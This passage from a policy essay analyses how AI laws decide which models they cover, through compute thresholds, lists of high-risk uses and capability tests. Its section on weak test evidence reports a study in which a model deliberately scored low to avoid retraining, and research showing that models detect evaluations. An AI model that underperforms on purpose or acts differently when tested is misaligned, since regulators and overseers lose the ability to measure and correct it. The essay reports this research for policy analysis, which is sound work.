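C / g^t

operations to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^25 once 6^t equals 10. That happens when t is about 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

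If training Grok-3 in early 2025 really took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula implies that a developer could have trained an equally capable model a year later with about 7.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold in California and New York. By about April 2027, the same capability would need less than 10^25 and would no longer trigger the European presumption either. Grok-3 would still be above both thresholds.

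The result depends heavily on g:

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time for the compute needed to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |

Researchers have to infer g from benchmark scores and from compute estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two or more. Benchmarks also measure general ability, but the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly than the average.

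A single value of g is too simple. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain measured on the largest models may therefore overstate what a developer with much less compute can achieve. The formula is probably more reliable for a fall from 10^26 to 10^25 than for a fall to 10^22.

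However, g may be rising because AI now does part of the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That overall pace also depends on how much compute the company has, so g has not necessarily doubled. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, which evaluates AI models, found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

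Even at the slowest rate in the table, g = 2, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP when a law passes needs about 3 × 10^24 FLOP five years later.

### Why a new number cannot correct both errors

Lawmakers could raise the threshold as more models cross it. To keep covering about the same share of models near the top, they would have to raise it as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs grows. If that compute grows 4.6 times a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to 2.1 × 10^27 after two years.

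That would exempt many more capable models, however dangerous they were. With g at 6, a model trained two years from now with just under 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP would be exempt, though it would be about as capable as one trained today with 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is far more compute than Epoch AI estimates for any model on its list.

If lawmakers instead wanted to keep covering every model as capable as today's 10^26 models, they would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. This would bring in many models from small companies and universities. The two corrected thresholds differ by a factor of more than 700, and no number in between would achieve both aims.

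The better correction depends on the law's purpose. If a law is meant to cover the frontier, its threshold should rise as the largest developers advance. Such a law uses their models as an early warning of what cheaper models will be able to do later. The threshold should fall if the law is meant to cover an absolute level of danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist.

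California's SB 53 combines the two aims. It defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But it also instructs the California Department of Technology, when reviewing the definition of a frontier model, to make sure the term applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Officials who follow this instruction will have good reason to recommend a higher compute threshold as training runs grow, even if models below it can already do what worried the legislature.

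### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that outside estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capabilities.

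In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below that threshold. If other developers have done the same, Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 may be too high, and regulators may have more trouble with capable models that fall below the threshold than with too many models above it.

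To know which Claude models the state laws leave out, we need to check that Anthropic counts compute the way the laws do. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, now takes considerable compute, so a figure that left it out would be a poor guide to whether the law covers a model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning.

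It is less clear how Anthropic counts successive versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each adding 2 × 10^25 operations of further training. SB 53 counts cumulative compute, so the third update reaches 1.2 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier model. A developer that counted only the new compute in each release would never report more than 6 × 10^25.

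SB 53 counts every integer or floating-point operation once, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so two developers that use identical chips for the same number of days can have very different totals. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic can push a model over the threshold without making it more capable.

Most of the Claude models from 2026 therefore probably fall outside the state definition, but Kaplan's statement does not establish which ones. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of Opus used less. He bases this on prices and chip counts, and he lowered his earlier estimates after Anthropic's announcement.

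If he is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. It must therefore publish a framework and report critical safety incidents. But SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a new Opus model below the threshold, even if that model were the best in the world at some task at release.

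backslashN draws a broader conclusion: that international agreements that rely on monitoring compute may no longer work, because dangerous training could soon fit into clusters that nobody watches. Nesov is more cautious. He replies that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. In his example, if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods cut that to a third, an equally capable model would still take 10^26. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute threshold can therefore remain a good guide to who will train the most capable model next year while becoming a poor guide to who can match this year's.

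Some alternatives to training compute would remain useful for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better training methods usually lower the loss, so a limit on loss would account for many of the efficiency gains that undermine a limit on compute. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could greatly improve a model at that stage without changing its measured loss.

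*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state report that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout a model's development. If lawmakers applied these standards to every AI company, a developer's duties would no longer depend entirely on whether it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

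### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer has a large model, the teacher, answer a huge number of questions and trains a small model, the student, to produce the same answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of finding patterns in raw text. If the developer has full access to the teacher, the student can also learn the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which provides more information than the answer alone.

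A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A student model with 20 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Training its teacher might have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Generating the teacher's answers also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for each token. If the teacher has 500 billion parameters and generates one trillion tokens of the training data, that adds 10^24 FLOP, and the total is still below 10^25. If it generates all 40 trillion tokens, that adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

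Under the AI Act, this difference could decide whether the student is in the strict tier. Recital 111 of the Act includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute, so a student trained on 40 trillion tokens generated by its teacher would exceed 10^25. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, and neither text includes the compute used to train the teacher. A company that distils a competitor's model may not know how large the teacher is, so it could struggle to calculate the student's compute under the AI Act.

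A distilled model is usually weaker than the model whose answers it was trained on, especially on tasks that the training examples did not include. The law may also cover the original model, whose developer can test it and limit what it answers before anyone copies it. Covering the original model helps only if the safeguards stop other companies from collecting the answers they want. New York's law once covered distilled models directly, but lawmakers removed that clause in 2026.

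### Compute spent when a model runs

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computing used to run a model and produce answers after release. Developers have found that more inference often gives better results. A reasoning model, for example, writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. A user can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt, or give parts of the problem to several copies.

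Under a training-compute threshold, using more compute to answer a question does not change a model's legal status, because its training compute stays the same. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. A chain of reasoning with 50,000 tokens takes about 10^16, and a hundred such attempts take about 10^18. That is 10,000 times as much compute as the short answer, but only a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

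Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it compiled its list. It could not estimate the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from benchmark scores because the usual relationship between the two did not hold for a model that used extra inference. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold rely on much the same relationship in reverse, using training compute to predict what a model can do.

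Extra inference works best on problems where someone can check the answer, such as whether a program runs, and it can't supply facts the model never learned. It also costs money each time, so it helps a criminal group less than it helps a well-funded laboratory. But a developer can use heavy inference to produce good answers and then train the next model on them, which makes the gain permanent. Only the European count clearly includes the compute spent on producing those answers.

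### What the 2021 list missed

The AI Act's lists have aged differently. When the European Commission proposed Annex III in April 2021, most AI products did one job, which providers could specify in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People used it to write essays, draft contracts, give medical advice and compare job applicants, and no entry on the list described a product with so many uses.

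Adding chatbots to the list would not have solved the problem, because Annex III classifies a system by its intended purpose and a general-purpose chatbot has no specific purpose. Listing all such systems would have applied the strict duties to tools used mostly to rewrite emails. If lawmakers had listed only specific uses, they would have had no way to regulate the company that built the model, which knows the most about it and can most easily fix it. The European threshold exists largely because the list could not deal with general-purpose models. Lawmakers added separate rules for models and used compute to decide which models faced the stricter ones.

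Article 25 of the final Act deals with part of the problem. A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by turning a chatbot into a CV-ranking service, takes on the duties of a provider.

Agents are harder to classify. These are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as reading files, sending messages and operating other software. Suppose a company sells an agent for general office work, and a manager asks it to choose five people to interview from 300 applicants. When the agent does this, it filters job applicants, which is a listed use, but the seller never advertised it for hiring. It is debatable whether the manager's one-sentence request changed the system's intended purpose, and the manager is unlikely to have thought about it.

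The list also leaves out some dangers because they don't arise from ordinary commercial use. Annex III covers AI that helps keep a power grid safe, but not an agent that attacks one. Nobody would market a product for making biological weapons, so a list of intended purposes is a poor way to regulate models that could help make them. Updating the list every month wouldn't fix this weakness.

Lists therefore become outdated less predictably than thresholds. A regulator who knows roughly how fast efficiency improves can estimate how much a compute threshold will miss in two years. In 2021 the Commission had no similar way to estimate when hundreds of millions of people would be using a product its list didn't cover.

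### What a list catches at any model size

The entries that lawmakers did write have needed little updating. The employment entry doesn't mention how a system works, so it covers a hiring tool whether the tool uses a simple statistical model or the latest language model. Better training methods don't change that.

A high-risk AI system can take very little compute to train. A company could adapt a language model with 100 million parameters to score CVs by training it on a billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 17 million times less than the European threshold. The tool could still reject thousands of qualified applicants because of their age or the country where they studied.

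As training gets cheaper, more of the capable models fall below a compute threshold. But more small companies can also afford to build hiring and credit-scoring tools, all of which are covered by a list of high-risk uses. Authorities then have more tools to supervise, and more harmless products need an exemption under Article 6(3).

Annex I has a similar advantage, because a product law applies to a lift whatever software the lift contains. But Annex I also depends on the product laws being kept up to date. Since machinery moved to Section B, the duties for AI in machinery have depended on replacement rules that the Commission still has to write.

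### Five cases compared

The table applies the lists and thresholds to five hypothetical systems. The three general models have no particular intended purpose, and their developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The forklift's AI recognises people and brakes before a collision, and machinery law requires an outside assessment of it. The last column applies to both California and New York.

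| System | Annex III uses | Annex I products | EU threshold of 10^25 | State threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener, 6 × 10^17 FLOP | High-risk | Not covered | Below | Below |
| Very large general model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Efficient general model, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk | Below |
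| Distilled general model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Below, though the Commission can designate it | Below |
| AI braking in a forklift | Not covered | Section B: duties will come through machinery law, due by August 2028 | Below | Below |

With g at 6, the efficient model could be as capable as one that took 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train a year earlier. It could therefore match a model the size of the very large one trained a year earlier, but only the EU would give it strict duties. The figure for the distilled model leaves out any compute used to generate its training data with the teacher model. The EU counts that compute, so enough of it would move the distilled model into the strict tier.

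If a company builds a CV screener on the distilled model, Annex III will cover the screener. The company will then have to check its data, keep records and arrange human oversight of hiring decisions. None of this would reveal whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

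## Using tests of capability as the legal trigger

A capability threshold would apply to a model that could carry out a cyberattack, however little compute its training took. Lawmakers have rarely set such thresholds. The AI Act comes closest, and the largest developers have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. Both show that turning an ability into a legal trigger requires settling many details, and companies can try to influence each one.

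### Five decisions behind one threshold

If lawmakers want strict duties for any model that can break into a company's computer network, they have to define the ability, choose a test, set a pass mark, and decide who runs the test and when. The table gives a hypothetical rule for each decision and one way to weaken it.

| Decision | Possible rule | Who could weaken it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Breaking into a company network | Lobbyists could get lawmakers to add "without human help", which leaves out models that assist a skilled hacker |
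| Test | 50 simulated networks | Technical experts from industry could choose networks that are unusually hard to enter |
| Pass mark | Success on 20 of the 50 | Developers could ask the regulator for 30, arguing that 20 catches harmless models |
| Who runs it | The developer, which reports the results | The developer could give the model poor tools or too little time |
| When | Before release and after major updates | The developer could call an update minor, or use the model internally for months without releasing it |

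The first row resembles the change California lawmakers made when they narrowed SB 53's wording on cyberattacks. Most people could understand that change by reading the bill, but far fewer could tell whether 50 simulated networks were a fair sample.

Having outsiders run the tests would help, but companies would still have some control over them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually let outside assessors see confidential information only under individually negotiated contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and want auditors to choose their own measures. They think that even with these changes, auditors cannot yet provide the highest level of assurance, which would rule out serious deception by the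 company.

### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The AI Act defines the "high impact capabilities" in Article 51 as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The legal test therefore compares a model with other models and does not mention any particular danger. The Commission expects, in its guidelines, that the required level will rise as models improve. A model that qualified in 2025 might therefore not qualify in 2027, even if it could do as much harm as before.

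Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" but names none. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Under Recital 111, any benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard. The European Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act but does not appear to have done so. In practice, the compute presumption determines which models enter the tier.

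Evidence about capability is more useful to a provider that wants an exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It would normally use benchmark results as evidence, so a company that advertises high scores to customers may want to show officials low ones. The provider has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, it cannot get an exemption by arguing that its safeguards have made a dangerous model safe.

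*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk, as the Act defines it, for the Act's systemic-risk rules to apply. If the courts agree, providers may have a second way to avoid those rules, because a provider could admit that its model is among the most advanced and still dispute the risk.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Because it can run its own evaluations, the Commission no longer has to rely on what providers tell it.

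### Designating a model below 10^25

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which could matter for models that run agents.

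Officials weigh these criteria case by case, so designation is a standard in Kaplow's sense. A company can keep arguing its case while they decide. Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal.

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model below 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models in the tier, so any designation should soon become public.

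One candidate is ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They call these judgements subjective, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. But Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of what a model might handle, so lawmakers evidently had biological models in mind.

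However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, these are generally models that pass the 10^23 FLOP mark and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces proteins, so it doesn't meet the output condition. The Commission says it included language because no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and nothing suggests that a company asked for this condition. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could revise them or interpret "general-purpose" more broadly. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly.

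Compute may be a bigger obstacle than they think. They report that the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But that version has 1.4 billion parameters, and with the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that is easiest to misuse fails both parts of the guidelines' test.

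### A worked example of a capability test

The Commission has at least studied what a capability test might look like. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a report for its Joint Research Centre, compared 33 models on four public benchmarks. These were MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

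They combined the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted total that best captures the differences between models. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

As an illustration, they set the pass mark at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nine of the 33 models reached it. The table shows three models for which this test and the compute threshold give different results. The compute figures are estimates from the rule of thumb, based on the model sizes and training data that the developers have published.

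| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU compute threshold | Capability score | Capability pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Below | 1.83 | Above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 × 10^24 | Below | 1.11 | Above |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | Above | 0.52 | Below |

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a demonstration with known faults, so these scores are rough. But DeepSeek-V3 came fifth of the 33 with about a third of the compute that would trigger the European presumption. A capability test would have put it in the tier, and Meta could have argued for removing Llama 3.1 405B.

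The result depends heavily on which model sets the pass mark. If officials had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview instead of GPT-4o, only two of the 33 models would have passed. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator and say that by July 2025 a stronger model than GPT-4o would have been more realistic. By contrast, removing any one of the four benchmarks barely changed the ranking. A company would therefore gain much more from lobbying for a stronger reference model than from lobbying to drop a benchmark. Few outsiders would notice the change of model, because it would look like a routine technical update.

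Small differences also matter near the pass mark. A version of Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would have put it in the same category as GPT-4o.

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages and clearing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro without further tests. They say the percentages are only illustrative, but the design gives developers a particularly strong incentive to manipulate the first test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4% on that test and 1.34 overall, well above the overall threshold. If its first score had been 3.5 points lower, it would have been cleared without taking the other three tests.

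### Why a low score proves little

Benchmarks become less able to distinguish between the best models as those models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might already be too easy by May 2025. By the end of that year, the best models scored above 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark designed to be hard for experts. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the benchmarks, pass mark and test instructions every six months. This would keep the test current but also give companies two chances a year to ask for an easier rule.

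Scores also depend on the tester's effort. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in reasoning, yet it scored −2.66 and came third from last. It repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the problem and explained it, but a developer that wanted a low score would have no reason to look for such problems.

They discuss two ways a developer might cheat: training a model to do badly on the tests, or testing it poorly. Their remedies include hidden questions, statistical checks and reports from whistleblowers. If the regulator gets a better result by the same method, its result should replace the developer's. They also expect companies to worry about their reputation, since a low score makes a model look weak. That worry should discourage cheating on tests of science and programming, which customers pay for. It would be a much weaker deterrent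 on a test of help with biological weapons, where a low score wouldn't reduce sales and may even be good publicity.

A model may also underperform on a test without its developer asking it to. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people could. These findings make a low score harder to trust, though they don't show that models routinely hide dangerous abilities from regulators.

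Another weakness of general benchmarks as a legal trigger is that none of the four measures a particular danger. A companion study in Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommends expensive safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This saves money, but it assumes that a model with dangerous skills will usually do well on general tests too, and most of those tests could not be run on ESM3.

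Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. For now, a high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. This problem is tolerable when a law uses tests to extend its coverage to more models, but much more serious when it uses them to exempt models.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

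When a developer writes its own capability thresholds, it makes all five decisions. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write their own thresholds, as does the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for measurable levels of risk and a point at which the risk becomes unacceptable, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that it gives too little guidance on turning these into a working system.

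Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, is one of the oldest of these frameworks. It specified the safeguards a model would need once it had certain dangerous capabilities. A model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

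Anthropic changed its policy twice in spring 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. In May, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it kept the wording of its existing weapons threshold but somewhat narrowed the security standard that models crossing it had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It then applied the stricter safeguards required at that threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

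In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies could set the pace. It also said that a company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its revised policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

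The first reason is a collective action problem much like the one Olson described, and it supports putting the duty in a law that binds every developer. The third reason counts against capability thresholds of any kind. Anthropic could not always tell which side of a threshold its own models were on, even with complete access to them and years of practice in testing them, and a regulator would usually know less.

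These reasons were also convenient for a company that wanted to keep developing models. Whatever its motives, Anthropic did not need to lobby anyone. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but not to ask permission. A law that took its trigger from such a framework would let companies change their own legal duties.

### Whether naming the danger discourages lobbying

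The best political argument for capability thresholds is that they are embarrassing to oppose. A legislator can vote to raise a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and call it a technical update, but voting in public to exempt models that help people make biological weapons is much harder. Capability thresholds also don't name particular industries that lawmakers could exempt, as they did with machinery by moving it to Section B.

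This protects the definition of the ability better than it protects the test, the pass mark or the timing. The change to SB 53 and the removal of SB 1047's clause on similar capabilities show that even the definition is not fully protected.

In March 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory and two other campaign groups warned that companies would keep lobbying over standards and thresholds while officials implemented the law. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it had identified 143 members of the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. More than half of them worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9% represented civil society.

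The count of committee seats comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and holding a seat is weak evidence of influence. Companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology, and small charities can rarely spare someone for years of technical meetings. But the imbalance is large, and few journalists follow how standards are drafted.

That committee mainly writes standards for high-risk systems, so industry's influence there affects the list-based tier as well. But a weak standard for hiring tools only makes the duties lighter, since the tools remain high-risk as long as Annex III lists them, while a weak capability test could remove a model from the strict tier altogether. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by putting a body with fewer ties to industry in charge of the test. The Joint Research Centre, for example, worked with a group of 15 outside experts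 on how to classify models.

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can still work when compute stops being a good guide to danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a compute threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models any safer. Testers do not need to know whether a model became capable through a huge training run, a better method or distillation. They can also measure abilities that depend on compute used after training, by letting the model reason for longer before answering.

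How easily lobbying can erode this advantage depends on how lawmakers combine the compute and capability triggers. If either trigger is enough to cover a model, a company that weakens the capability test exempts only models below the compute threshold. If a model must meet both conditions, weakening the test could exempt the largest models too. The AI Act has elements of both designs, because evidence of capability can bring a model below the compute threshold into the tier or let one above it out.

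## Who may change the list or the number later

Lists, compute thresholds and capability tests all become outdated, so what a law covers in five years depends partly on who may revise it. The AI Act lets the European Commission change both Annex III and the compute threshold by delegated act. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently used neither power, and California's first official review of its definitions was due within weeks.

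### How the Commission can add a use to Annex III

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add a use if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. The article lists 11 factors for judging the risk, including how widely people use the system, whether they can opt out of its results, how easily someone can reverse a bad result, how much good the system does, and whether other EU laws already deal with the danger. The Commission can act before anyone is injured, because documented "significant concerns" about likely harm also count.

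The limit to existing areas matters most for products that nobody foresaw. Software that chooses tenants might fit under essential services, but a chatbot that keeps lonely people company doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight areas. Adding a ninth would take a new law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the listed uses every year, but it need not review the areas until August 2028, and then only every four years. The compute threshold has no separate review date. It is due for review only as part of a general evaluation of the Act by August 2029, though the Commission may look at it sooner. This is odd, since the threshold goes out of date faster than most of Annex III.

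Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Under the EU treaties, blocking an act takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so a few opponents cannot stop a new entry, whereas they can under the Rotterdam Convention. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

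The delay to the high-risk duties seems to have postponed this power too, because Article 7 is in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III. The Commission received the power for five years from August 2024, so only 20 months would be left by then. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, which gives opponents of a longer list another chance to block additions.

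### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) was the first of these reviews. It came out in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and relied mostly on evidence from mid-2025 or earlier. It proposed no change to Annex III.

The Commission received 547 replies to a consultation, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. About 20% wanted new or broader entries, and most did not support removing any. The Commission also reported that a substantial number thought the list was adequate, but it included everyone who skipped the question in that group.

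It then looked at 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had gathered between January 2024 and May 2025, mainly from news reports. About 30% deserved closer study, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably belonged to one of the eight areas. Existing entries covered many of them, but a considerable number did not clearly match any listed use, and many of these involved political disinformation.

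The Commission decided to keep watching these cases, along with therapy chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening, and car and home insurance. It had good reasons to wait, because its guidelines on the existing entries were not ready, the high-risk duties had not started to apply, and many governments thought changes would be premature.

Waiting may not produce the evidence needed, however. The duty to report serious incidents will cover providers of high-risk systems but not providers of unlisted ones. Once it starts, officials will learn much more about hiring tools than about debt collection, where mistakes rarely make the news. The 1971 drug treaty's demand for evidence of harm caused a similar problem. The Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities, which could help if they look beyond the systems they already supervise.

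The review did find a gap in the Act's list of banned practices, which did not cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Only a new law can change that list. Yet negotiators had already agreed on 7 May to ban these systems, about two weeks before the Commission submitted its report. Legislation, supposedly the slower procedure, was faster here because the images had alarmed the public and a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

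### How the Commission can change 10^25

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Developers could cite this wording to ask for a higher threshold, and their critics to ask for a lower one.

The article also doesn't require the Commission to show that a higher number would leave the public equally protected. The rise that France and Germany wanted would therefore need only one delegated act and no objection from the Parliament or the Council. A very large rise might be open to challenge in court, because delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law, and leaving no models in the strict tier would arguably change an essential one.

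The internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 also set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis. The Commission thus put a review that might shrink the tier ahead of work that might help it designate models below 10^25, though the review could also have lowered the threshold.

Bertuzzi describes the dispute as a test of how well adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and a new threshold could change their duties in the middle of a run. The Commission could avoid much of this problem by applying a new threshold only to training that starts at least six months after it announces the change.

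### The power that California removed

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general issue regulations that changed which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology will instead recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definitions will change only if the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it or lets it become law.

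If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will by then have fallen to a sixth of what it was at the time of the recommendation. The bill would also have to go through committees in both houses, where opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 have already won several changes.

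The attorney general could have raised the threshold as well as lowered it, so removing that power did not necessarily narrow the law. The opponents presumably thought an official who enforces the law was more likely to extend it. The yearly recommendations will at least let outsiders compare what the experts advised with what the legislature did.

The law kept one power to make regulations, which lets California's emergency services office designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal rules must be at least roughly as strict, so designating them need not weaken the law. The office cannot use this power to bring a new model or company into scope.

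Since New York now shares California's definitions, if either state changed its number alone, developers would again face two standards. Each legislature therefore has a reason to wait for the other. Illinois passed its own law on frontier developers in July 2026, so a coordinated change could eventually involve three states.

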